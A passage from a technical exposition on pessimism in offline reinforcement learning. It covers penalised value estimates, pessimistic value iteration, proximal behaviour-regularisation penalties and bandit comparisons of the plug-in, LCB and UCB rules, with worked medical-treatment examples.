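| 0 | 0.90, 0.80, 1.00 | C | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.50 | A | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.78, 0 | B | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The bound decreases with each row of the table, but the true loss is lowest in the middle row. In this dataset, any $\alpha$ from about 0.12 to 0.72 picks the best arm.

We can locate the best strength more exactly if we know how loose the uncertainties are. Suppose every policy's estimation error is really at most $c\,\mu^\pi$, for some $c$ below 1. The same derivation then gives

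$$\text{SubOpt} \le \inf_{\pi}\Big(V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) + (c+\alpha)\,\mu^{\pi}(\rho)\Big) + \sup_{\pi}\,(c-\alpha)\,\mu^{\pi}(\rho).$$

Up to $\alpha = c$, this bound falls or stays level, for the reason already given. Beyond $c$, the supremum term is negative and falls in proportion to the smallest uncertainty of any policy, while the infimum term rises at least as fast. The bound is therefore smallest at $\alpha = c$. With Hoeffding margins, $c$ is often well below 1, which explains the remark by Buckman and colleagues. But we cannot determine $c$ from the data, and finding a good $\alpha$ without trying policies out is a separate problem.

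A penalty also has to differ between policies to affect which one is chosen. If the analyst subtracts 50 from the estimated value of every policy, the ranking and the choice stay the same. In the general bound, the supremum term falls by 50 and the infimum term rises by 50. The same thing happens if every state-action pair has the same Bellman uncertainty $u$, since every policy's value uncertainty is then $u/(1-\gamma)$. A method's estimates can therefore be below the true values with high probability, which is the condition for removing the supremum term, and the method can still be exactly as bad as the plug-in method.

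What helps is a lower limit that is high for at least one good policy. If $\tilde V^\pi(\rho)$ is below the true value for every policy, the general bound reduces to

$$\text{SubOpt} \le V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - \sup_{\pi} \tilde V^{\pi}(\rho).$$

The loss is at most the best true value minus the highest lower limit. Buckman and colleagues describe the policy with the highest lower limit as the one that does best in the worst plausible world.

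### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues analyse an algorithm that applies the penalty during planning. Jamieson presents it for the setting used earlier, with $H$ stages, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a margin $b_h(s,a)$ for the estimated transitions at each stage. It works backwards from the end:

1. Set $\tilde V_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state.
2. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, compute for every state and action
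$$\tilde Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s') - b_h(s,a),\; 0\Big\}.$$
3. Let $\tilde\pi_h(s)$ be the action with the highest $\tilde Q_h(s,a)$, and let $\tilde V_h(s)$ be that highest value.

The last stage needs no penalty, because its rewards are known and nothing follows it. The floor at zero comes from Jin and colleagues. Jamieson leaves it out, but without it the penalised values can become negative, and the margin $b_h$ is derived on the assumption that they stay between 0 and $H$.

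In the diuretic example, withholding the drug in one of the Michigan states had an estimated value of 80 on the scale from −100 to +100, and giving it had an estimated value of 100, based on a single patient. If the state has about 3,800 records, Hoeffding margins that hold for all 120 state-action pairs at once give withholding a margin of about 7 and a penalised value of 73. The margin for the single treated patient is wider than the whole scale, so the penalised value of treatment is −100 and the policy withholds the drug. Planning then uses 73 as the state's value when choosing actions on earlier days, so the policy no longer steers patients towards this state because of one lucky outcome.

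The guarantee has two parts. The first is that the estimate never exceeds what the chosen policy really earns:

$$\tilde V_h(s) \le V_h^{\tilde\pi}(s) \le V_h^{*}(s).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because no policy beats the best one. The left-hand one goes by induction from the last stage. It is trivial at stage $H+1$, where both values are zero. Suppose it holds at stage $h+1$, and write $a = \tilde\pi_h(s)$. If the floor applies, $\tilde V_h(s)$ is zero, which no true value is below. Otherwise, using $P_hV$ for the average of $V$ over the next state,

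$$\tilde V_h(s) = r_h + \hat P_h \tilde V_{h+1} - b_h \;\le\; r_h + P_h \tilde V_{h+1} \;\le\; r_h + P_h V^{\tilde\pi}_{h+1} = V_h^{\tilde\pi}(s).$$

The first step uses the margin, which limits how far $\hat P_h \tilde V_{h+1}$ can exceed $P_h \tilde V_{h+1}$. The second uses the induction hypothesis.

The other part bounds the loss. By what we have just shown, the loss from stage $h$ onwards is at most $D_h = V^*_h - \tilde V_h$. Let $a^*$ be the best policy's action in state $s$. The algorithm takes the action with the highest penalised value, so $\tilde V_h(s) \ge \tilde Q_h(s,a^*)$, and

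$$D_h(s) \;\le\; P_h V^*_{h+1} - \hat P_h \tilde V_{h+1} + b_h \;=\; P_h D_{h+1} + (P_h - \hat P_h)\tilde V_{h+1} + b_h \;\le\; P_h D_{h+1} + 2b_h,$$

with every term evaluated at $(s,a^*)$. The gap at one stage is at most two margins plus the expected gap at the next stage. Repeating this to the end follows the path of the best policy:

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\tilde\pi}(\rho) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{s,a} w_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\, b_h(s,a).$$

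Jamieson's bound for the plug-in method has the same sum plus a second one, over the path of the learned policy. The second sum limits how much the method overestimates that policy's value, and it can be enormous if the policy visits states with little data. Penalising makes the transitions no easier to estimate, but it removes the second sum because the penalised estimate does not overestimate the learned policy's value.

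The decomposition by Jin and colleagues also gives this result. The penalty keeps every one-step error $\iota_h$ between 0 and twice the margin. The spurious correlation is minus the sum of these errors along the learned policy's path, so it cannot be positive. The optimisation error is not positive either, because the algorithm maximises its own estimates. The intrinsic uncertainty along the best policy's path is the only term left in the bound.

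Jin and colleagues place a weaker requirement on the margins than Buckman and colleagues do, because they need the limit to hold only for the value functions that the algorithm computes, not for all value functions at once. In Jamieson's setting, the version of Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function is therefore enough, by the same argument as for the plug-in method.

The assumption about the data is also weak. Given the current state and action, each recorded reward and next state must come from the real environment, but the recorded actions can be chosen in any way, including by people who changed how they chose as they saw results.

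Even without the supremum, the bound may need a great deal of data. With eight stages, 60 states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, Jamieson's formula requires about 117,000 records of each state-action pair on the best policy's path, at every stage, to keep the loss below a tenth of the largest possible total. The Michigan dataset would have about 470 records per state and day if they were spread evenly. With that much data, a hospital would get a better policy from pessimism only if the true errors were far below the Hoeffding margins, or if it used tighter margins based on observed variances.

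No method can avoid the uncertainty along the best policy's path altogether. Jin and colleagues prove this for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ known features. Write $m_h$ for the square root in the earlier margin for linear features, computed from the records at stage $h$. For every method there is some environment and dataset where the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of

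$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[m_h].$$

Their upper bound for pessimistic value iteration is this same sum multiplied by about $dH$ and a logarithm. In that sense the algorithm is nearly optimal, but with eight stages and one feature for each of 120 pairs, $dH$ is 960, so the gap between the two bounds is wide.

Lower confidence bounds also weaken the coverage requirement when decisions do not affect later states. Wan, Li and Wu (*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, 2026) study a bandit where the analyst sees a description of each patient before choosing a treatment and knows the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. Picking the policy with the highest estimate requires the behaviour policy to have sometimes taken every action that any candidate policy would take, whereas picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound requires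 this only for the best policy's actions. They extend the result from average reward to other criteria, such as the average outcome among the worst-off 5% of patients, and the loss still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Wan and colleagues also handle missing records better than an earlier method, which set a policy's value to minus infinity if the policy would give some patients an action never recorded for similar patients. They assume the worst possible outcome for those patients only. If those patients make up 1% of the total, this lowers the policy's estimated average by at most 1% of the range of outcomes, and the estimate still uses the records of the other 99%.

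### Choosing the safest policy or the least promising world

"Assume the worst plausible world" can mean two different things. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, separate them. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of environments that fit the data, and $J_M(\pi)$ the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. *Policy-centric* pessimism finds the worst case for each policy and then picks the policy whose worst case is best:

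$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{M \in \mathcal M} J_M(\pi).$$

*Value-centric* pessimism finds the environment in which even the best policy earns least, and then picks the best policy for that environment:

$$\hat M = \arg\min_{M \in \mathcal M}\, \max_{\pi} J_M(\pi), \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi J_{\hat M}(\pi).$$

Their example has one state, two actions and two environments that fit the data:

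| | Value of action x | Value of action y | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst case | 0.49 | 0 | |

Policy-centric pessimism compares the worst-case values of x and y, 0.49 and 0, and takes x. Value-centric pessimism compares the best values achievable in environments 1 and 2, 1 and 0.51, selects environment 2 because its value is lower, and takes y. Taking x loses only 0.02 if environment 2 is the real one, while taking y loses all the available value, 1, if environment 1 is.

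The penalised methods above are policy-centric, because they compute a separate lower bound on each policy's value. Value-centric pessimism arises in methods that, like Q-learning, estimate only the *optimal* value function. Such a method uses the data to find a set of plausible optimal value functions. These give the value of the best policy in each environment but generally not the values of other policies there, so the method cannot work out the worst case for an arbitrary policy.

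Liu and colleagues add an example with a safe third action. Action x is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, y is worth 0 and 1, and z is worth 0.99 in both. The best value is 1 in both environments, so value-centric pessimism picks one of them and takes x or y, at the risk of losing 1. Action z never loses more than 0.01 relative to the best action. Policy-centric pessimism would choose z, and so does the method that Liu and colleagues propose, which minimises the largest loss over the plausible environments, with an allowance for environments whose own best policy the data cover poorly. The method needs only the set of plausible optimal value functions as input.

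They also prove that good coverage of the best policy is sometimes not enough. In their construction, one of two first actions pays slightly more, by $\Delta$, and leads to a good branch. Optimal play earns 1 afterwards in either branch. In the good branch, a well-recorded action earns it. In the bad branch, that action earns nothing, and the 1 comes from one of two unrecorded actions, of which the other costs 2. The learner has only four candidate value functions to choose from, and the coverage ratio $C^\star$ is at most 2. Even so, a learner that cannot tell which first action leads to the good branch has to guess, and a wrong guess loses about 1. To bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of records proportional to at least

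$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\; \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

This is consistent with the guarantees for finite tables, whose data requirements also grow with the number of states $S$. It means that an analyst with millions of states cannot avoid that growth just by having a short list of candidate value functions.

### Penalties for leaving the recorded behaviour

All of this assumes a usable measure of uncertainty. *Proximal* methods do without one and penalise a policy for differing from the behaviour policy. Let $\hat\beta(a \mid s) = n(s,a)/n(s)$ be the share of records in state $s$ that show action $a$. The total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\hat\beta$ in state $s$ is

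$$\text{TV}_s(\pi,\hat\beta) = \frac12 \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\beta(a \mid s)\big|.$$

If $\pi$ always gives the drug in a state where doctors gave it to 30% of patients, the distance is 0.7. The proximal estimate is the plug-in equation with this penalty at every step:

$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V^\pi(s')\Big] - \frac{\alpha\,\text{TV}_s(\pi,\hat\beta)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

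Buckman and colleagues derive this penalty from the uncertainty-aware one. Consider the uncertainty of taking action $a$ once and following the behaviour policy from then on:

$$g(s,a) = u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu^{\hat\beta}(s').$$

The difference in value uncertainty between $\pi$ and $\hat\beta$ is the discounted sum, along the path of $\pi$ in the empirical model, of

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\beta(a \mid s)\big)\, g(s,a).$$

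Bellman uncertainty is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and value uncertainty at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so $g$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Now put this maximum in place of $g$ for the actions that $\pi$ takes more often than the behaviour policy, and zero for those it takes less often. The sum becomes $\text{TV}_s(\pi,\hat\beta)/(1-\gamma)^2$. Writing $p^\pi$ for its discounted total along the path,

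$$\mu^{\pi}(\rho) \le \mu^{\hat\beta}(\rho) + p^{\pi}(\rho).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is chosen. Subtracting the second term gives the proximal penalty.

Buckman and colleagues conclude that a proximal method is an uncertainty-aware method with a trivial uncertainty function. This is slightly loose, because if $u$ were at its cap for every pair, $g$ would be the same for every action, the differences between policies would cancel, and there would be no penalty. The proximal penalty comes from treating added actions as completely unknown and dropped actions as perfectly known. Their main point still holds. The right-hand side above is never smaller than $\mu^\pi(\rho)$, so an analyst who can compute $\mu^\pi$ has a tighter limit.

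The corresponding guarantee, their Theorem 4, is

$$\text{SubOpt} \le \inf_{\pi}\Big(V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) + \mu^{\pi}(\rho) + \alpha\,p^{\pi}(\rho)\Big) + \sup_{\pi}\Big(\mu^{\pi}(\rho) - \alpha\,p^{\pi}(\rho)\Big).$$

The paper's claim that the supremum term cannot be positive at $\alpha = 1$ is a slip. For the behaviour policy, $p^\pi$ is zero, so the term is at least $\mu^{\hat\beta}(\rho)$, and by the inequality above it is exactly that. The slip matters little when the data come from the behaviour policy, because they usually determine that policy's value well. Taking $\pi = \hat\beta$ in the infimum shows that the method loses at most $2\mu^{\hat\beta}(\rho)$ more than copying the behaviour policy would.

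At that strength, the method is equivalent to copying. Changing the action in a state can gain at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in estimated value, while moving all the probability to a new action adds a penalty of $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, no change gains more than its penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every $\alpha$ from 0.01 upwards gives pure imitation. In their experiments, Buckman and colleagues folded the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ into $\alpha$ and then set $\alpha$ to 1 on the grid, which makes the penalty 10,000 times weaker than the formula's.

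Below the threshold, the best policy for given estimated action values keeps each action's recorded share unless its value falls short of the best action's by more than the penalty for moving probability. The shares of all actions that fall short by more than this go to the best action. Suppose doctors chose equally often among three treatments worth 0.9, 0.65 and 0.2, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of probability moved. The third treatment is worth 0.7 less than the first, so its share moves to the first. The second is worth only 0.25 less, so it keeps its share. The new policy uses the first treatment two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, for an average value of 0.82. The behaviour policy averaged 0.58, and always choosing the first treatment would average 0.9.

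More data would not close that last gap. A billion records would give almost perfect estimates of the three values, but the policy would still use the second treatment a third of the time, because the penalty for moving probability does not depend on the number of records. A penalty based on uncertainty would have shrunk to almost nothing with that much data.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with a neural network, using a bandit whose actions are points in the plane. The value of a point is minus its squared distance from the origin, and the 10,000 recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). The learner is TD3+BC, a widely used method that maximises estimated value and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Under all three penalties tried, the learned action ended up between the origin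 and the cluster. The penalty explains why. If it is the squared distance from (2, 2), with the same weight as the value, the best compromise is (1, 1), however many samples there are.

Proximal penalties can also reject an action that the data cover well. Suppose the good arm, worth 0.99, has 10,000 pulls, and a bad arm, worth 0.01, has 990,000. The good arm's average is accurate to within about 0.015, so a lower confidence bound rule picks it. At full strength, the proximal method copies the recorded mixture, in which the good arm has only 1% of the pulls, and earns 0.02. Buckman and colleagues make a similar argument about mixed datasets. Adding many random decisions to a small set of expert demonstrations makes imitation worse, but an uncertainty-aware method can still follow the expert if there are enough expert records to make the margins small.

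### The 2020 forecast and the methods of 2026

Most deep offline methods as of 2020 were close to the proximal family. Buckman and colleagues place six of them there, including Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ and two successors, BEAR and CQL. The methods differ mainly in how they measure or enforce closeness to the data. Behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC) is a general framework that covers most of these variants.

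Two others, MOPO and MOReL, learn a model of the environment and plan pessimistically in it. Buckman and colleagues count them as uncertainty-aware. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the reward used in such methods as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

which is the penalised equation again with $\lambda$ as the strength. The uncertainty $u$ usually comes from the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which is not a proven limit on the error.

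In 2020 Buckman and colleagues advised researchers to stop working on proximal methods. They expected better uncertainty estimates for neural networks to bring dramatic improvements and make these methods obsolete.

*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes constraints on the policy as the most direct and widely adopted solution, but adds that their success depends heavily on choosing the right strength. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (October 2026) still describes keeping policies close to the recorded behaviour as common practice, citing BCQ, BEAR, BRAC, TD3+BC and later related methods. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) presents a newer method of this kind, which trains a generative model of the recorded actions and uses it to anchor both the policy and the value estimates.

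Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote many of the existing methods in a common form and combined their parts. Two of the new combinations, TD3-AWR and MoBRAC, did best and substantially beat the established methods. Both build on proximal methods. TD3-AWR uses advantage-weighted regression, which favours recorded actions that turned out well, and MoBRAC uses BRAC. This is better evidence than most older comparisons, because Jackson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often tuned their methods by running them in the real environment without reporting it.

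Work on uncertainty-aware deep methods also continues. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects, as Buckman and colleagues did, that proximal methods tie the policy to a behaviour policy that may be poor. It reports an advantage on messy data, such as records of random behaviour, where imitation helps little.

The main obstacle for these methods has been estimating uncertainty accurately. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policies worse. Researchers also disagree about what the ensembles measure. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the variance of an ensemble mixes ignorance due to a lack of data with randomness in the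 environment, and that earlier papers interpreted the penalty as one, the other or both. Only ignorance should count against a policy in the penalised equation, since an action with random results can still have a well-measured average.

The forecast was conditional on good uncertainty estimates, so its failure does not refute the theory behind it. Buckman and colleagues wrote that proximal methods would remain useful until someone found such estimates.

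Proximal methods now have a theory of their own. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) describes pessimism and policy regularisation as the two prominent ways to stabilise offline learning. It studies a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another, and cites recent proofs that this penalty can substantially change how much data a learner needs. Liu and colleagues show that, with such a penalty, a number of records proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough even when the data cover only the best policy, where the previous result required $1/\varepsilon^4$. However, their $\varepsilon$ measures the loss after the penalty is subtracted from every policy's value, including the best one's. A policy can be optimal by that measure and still fall short in actual reward, as the policy that kept using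 the second treatment did.

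## Deciding whether the penalty is worth having

The bound for penalised choice never rises as the penalty gets stronger, which is a reason to use full-strength pessimism. The main objection is that the plug-in rule, the LCB rule and even an optimistic rule all have nearly the best possible worst case in bandits with given counts. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves this result.

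### The 1,000-arm bandit with its means swapped

In the bandit with 10,000 pulls of the first arm and one pull of each of the other 999, we can keep the counts but swap the payouts, so that the first arm pays with probability 0.01 and each of the others with probability 0.99.

The plug-in rule picks an arm with an average of 1. About 989 of the 999 arms have one, and all of them are equally good, so the rule loses nothing unless all 999 pulls failed. The LCB rule picks the first arm and loses 0.98, the same amount the plug-in rule lost in the original problem. The first arm's average is about 0.01 and its margin is 0.023, so its penalised value is about −0.013. The Hoeffding margin for a single pull is 2.3, which puts every other arm at −1.3 or lower.

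Capping the margins at 1 hardly helps. A lucky arm then has a penalised value of 0, slightly above the first arm's −0.013. But if the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, its penalised value rises to about 0.027, so the capped rule picks the first arm and loses 0.94.

None of this contradicts the guarantee for penalised choice. In the swapped problem, the infimum term with the penalty at full strength is about 1.03, which comes from choosing the first arm, so the guarantee does not rule out any outcome here.

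### Nearly the same worst case for every rule

Xiao and colleagues study all three rules together. With $k$ arms and $n_i$ records of arm $i$, they choose the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives the plug-in rule. Setting $\kappa = -\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ gives an LCB rule, and the same number with a plus sign gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule from online learning. True means lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

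Let $n_{\min}$ be the smallest count. For every $\kappa$ between the two extremes, the expected loss in the worst problem with these counts is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $\delta$ is a number that shrinks at about the same rate as the bound. They also prove that no rule of any kind can bring its worst case below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. The two results differ by a constant and a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(kn)}$, with $n$ the total number of records.

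An example with two arms shows why the least-sampled arm matters so much. Suppose the analyst knows that one arm is worth exactly 0.5, and has $n$ noisy records of another, worth either $0.5 + \Delta$ or $0.5 - \Delta$. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and both cases are equally likely, even the best rule picks the worse arm with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt n)$, which loses $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.75/\sqrt n$, every rule has an expected loss of at least $0.17/\sqrt n$ in one of the two cases, and more records of the known arm would not lower this bound.

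The position is worse still when many arms have few records. In the 1,000-arm bandit, suppose the first arm never gives a reward, one of the other 999 always does, and the remaining 998 do with probability 0.03. The good arm's single pull gave a reward, but so did the single pulls of about 30 bad arms, and the data can't distinguish these arms from the good one. If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the 999, no rule finds it more than about 3.3% of the time, so every rule has an average loss of at least about 0.94. A rule's worst-case loss is at least as high as its average, so this bound also applies to the worst case with these counts. Xiao and colleagues prove their general lower bound in the same way, by averaging over a well-chosen set of problems.

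Their upper bound is not very informative for datasets this thin, because "nearly the best" allows for large constants. With 1,000 arms, the bound drops below 1 only once every arm has about 1,100 records. But the calculation above shows that their conclusion still holds for the 1,000-arm counts, because every rule, including the plug-in rule, can lose almost everything.

### Which problems suit which rule

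The rules share a worst case, but they reach it on different problems. Number the arms from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which arm $i$ falls short of the best. Xiao and colleagues bound the expected loss of the plug-in rule by

$$\min_i\left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(k/\delta)}{n_i}} + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(k/\delta)}{n_j}}\right) + \delta$$

and that of the LCB rule by

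$$\min_i\left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_i}}\right) + \delta.$$

For the LCB bound to be small, one good arm must have many records. For the plug-in bound to be small, every arm worse than that one must have many records too. The extra maximum in the plug-in bound corresponds to the supremum term of Buckman and colleagues, but it is slightly smaller because it ignores the arms that are better than $i$. Mistaking a good arm for a slightly worse one does little harm. The UCB bound replaces both square roots in the plug-in bound with $\max_{j>i}\sqrt{8\log(k/\delta)/n_j}$, so it can be small when the worse arms have many records, even if the good arm has few.

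The bounds and the actual losses in the two versions of the 1,000-arm bandit, with $\delta = 0.05$, are as follows. "None" means the bound is above 1.

| | Plug-in | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arm good, others bad: bound | none | 0.14 | none |
| First arm good, others bad: loss | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| First arm bad, others good: bound | none | none | 0.14 |
| First arm bad, others good: loss | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

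The plug-in rule loses nothing in the swapped problem, even though its bound is too loose to guarantee this. The bounds are therefore a rough guide to which rule does better. Xiao and colleagues ran simulations to check them.

In one set of bandit problems with 100 arms, the behaviour policy played one arm often and the rest rarely. The LCB rule did best, both when the favoured arm was the best of the 100 and when it was only the tenth best. When the behaviour policy instead neglected the best arm, or the ten best, and played all the others evenly, the UCB rule did best. With two arms, LCB and UCB each did best on half of the problems.

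Having more arms favours pessimism. Suppose $m$ of the $k$ arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one record each. The UCB rule's bound can be as good as the LCB rule's only if the well-recorded arms are exactly the $m$ worst. With ten arms, five of them well recorded, this is true for only one of the 252 possible selections. In simulations on up to 10,000 random problems for each number of arms, the share of problems on which the LCB rule did best quickly approached 1 as the number of arms grew.

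Doctors usually give treatments they expect to work, so real records favour the LCB rule even more than a random selection would. The swapped problem resembles a new drug that only a few patients have received but that is much better than the standard one. With a strong enough penalty, the LCB rule will always keep the standard drug in that situation.

### No rule is best on every problem

In online bandits, a single rule can be close to the best on each problem, at least in the long run. Xiao and colleagues proved that this is impossible offline. They consider only rules whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and for each problem they take the lowest loss that any of these rules achieves. No single rule stays within a constant factor of that lowest loss on every problem.

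Their proof uses two arms with normal rewards and a pair of mirror-image problems, one where arm 1 is better and one where arm 2 is. A rule with a slight bias towards arm 1 beats the plug-in rule on the first of these problems and does worse on its mirror image. The plug-in rule balances the two losses, so no rule can do better than it on both. Yet on each problem some biased rule does far better. For any rule, the ratio between its loss and the lowest achievable loss is, on some problem, at least

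$$\frac{n_{\min}}{n_{\min}+4}\,\exp\left(\frac{\beta^2}{4} + \frac{\beta\sqrt{n_{\min}}}{4}\right),$$

where $\beta > 0$ is larger if the comparison admits rules with a worse worst case. For $\beta = 1$ and 100 records of the less-sampled arm, the ratio is about 15, and it grows without limit as data accumulate.

When Xiao and colleagues describe this as arbitrarily larger regret, they are referring to the ratio between two very small numbers. In their construction, with 100 records of the less-sampled arm, the plug-in rule picks the wrong arm in fewer than one in three million datasets. An analyst with that much data on both arms has little reason to care which rule is 15 times better. The theorem shows that no rule is universally best, but the swapped-means example is the more serious warning for someone with little data.

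### A criterion under which pessimism wins

Since neither the plain worst case nor a problem-by-problem comparison separates the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose a third criterion. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best arm's value. They define that difficulty as the expected error of a good estimate of the best arm's mean when the analyst is told which arm is best. With normal rewards of standard deviation 1, this error is about 0.008 if the best arm has 10,000 records. If it has one record, the error can be a large part of the range.

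Under this criterion, the LCB rule's worst ratio is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, whatever the counts. For the plug-in and UCB rules, there are sequences of datasets on which the ratio grows faster than any multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. In the original 1,000-arm bandit, the plug-in rule's loss of 0.98 counts heavily against it because the best arm's value is easy to predict. The LCB rule has the same loss in the swapped version, but it counts much less there because each of the best arms has a single record.

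The choice of weights largely determines the result, because the LCB rule guarantees a loss of at most about twice the uncertainty of the best arm. Xiao and colleagues accordingly call their result a characterisation of pessimism. It identifies the situation in which pessimism helps, namely when the data contain enough information to predict the value of the best choice. The analyst usually has to judge whether a dataset meets this condition from how the data were generated.

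The claim that the plug-in method has large worst-case error must specify which problems are included. Over all bandits with the given counts, the claim is true, but it is equally true of every other method. It is a reason to prefer pessimism only when the set is limited to problems whose data cover at least one good policy.

### As the data approach expert behaviour

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* takes the worst case over such a limited set. It draws the $N$ records at random instead of fixing the counts, and requires the best arm to supply at least a share $1/C^\star$ of them on average. The original 1,000-arm bandit has $C^\star \approx 1.1$. The swapped one has $C^\star = 10{,}999$, because each of its best arms has only one of the 10,999 records. Any moderate limit on $C^\star$ therefore excludes the swapped bandit.

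Within this set, the plug-in rule's average loss can still be about 0.29 however large the dataset is. The LCB rule's expected loss is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\log(2Nk)}{N}},$$

which shrinks to zero. For $C^\star \ge 2$, no rule can do better than a constant times $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, so the LCB rule is optimal apart from the logarithm. In this setting, then, the plug-in rule's large error is avoidable.

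When the best arm supplies more than half of the records, a much simpler rule does better still. It ignores the rewards and picks the most-played arm, which is imitation in its simplest form. If the best arm's share is $q > 1/2$, the expected loss of this rule is at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\right)^N.$$

If the best arm's share is two thirds, the error bound for imitation, which picks the most common arm, is 0.003 with 100 records. If the share is 90%, the bound is 0.00004 with only 20 records. The error bound for the LCB rule shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. But imitation fails completely once the best arm's share can be below one half, because another arm may then be the most common.

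The paper proves that, in bandits, no single LCB rule can both match imitation on near-expert data and stay optimal on mixed data. As the penalty grows, the LCB rule turns into the most-played-arm rule, and as the penalty shrinks, it turns into the plug-in rule. To obtain an exponentially small loss at $C^\star = 1.5$, the penalty has to grow with a power of $N$. But a penalty that strong makes the loss shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$ on some bandit with $C^\star = 6$. An analyst who doesn't know $C^\star$ therefore cannot choose a penalty that is right for both cases.

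The penalty in the paper's algorithm is much larger than Hoeffding's inequality requires. With two arms and 10,000 records, an arm with 9,000 records has a penalty of 1.5 and an arm with 1,000 has a penalty of 4.6. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this difference of 3.1 makes the rule pick the more common arm whatever the rewards were. An analyst who used the published formula on a dataset of this size would mostly be imitating past choices. The theorem describes how fast the loss shrinks, and it gives little help in choosing a penalty for a particular dataset.

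The conflict disappears when the analyst sees a state, such as a type of patient, before each decision. With $S$ states, where $S$ is at least 2, and no effect of decisions on later states, the LCB rule's expected loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{N}} + \frac SN,$$

leaving out logarithms. No method can do substantially better for any $C^\star$, and the rule does not need to know $C^\star$. The $S/N$ term comes from states where the best action happens to have no record at all.

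With 60 patient types and 60,000 records, the expression is 0.001 for purely expert data, where $C^\star = 1$. It rises to about 0.004 at $C^\star = 1.01$ and about 0.033 at $C^\star = 2$, so a small amount of other behaviour in the data adds little. For problems with transitions, the paper proves a rate of $1/N$ for nearly expert data and about $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ otherwise, and conjectures that the rate changes between them in the same smooth way.

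### When average loss matters

Worst-case analysis requires a guarantee for every problem in the set, however unlikely. A *Bayesian* analyst instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible problems, and updates it on the data to obtain a posterior. If the aim is to minimise the average loss under the posterior, the uncertainty of an option does not matter. Write $r(a)$ for the unknown true value of arm $a$. The average loss from choosing $\hat a$ is

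$$\mathbb E\big[\max_a r(a) \mid D\big] - \mathbb E\big[r(\hat a)\mid D\big].$$

The choice of arm affects only the second term, so the best rule is a plug-in rule that picks the arm with the highest posterior mean, with no penalty.

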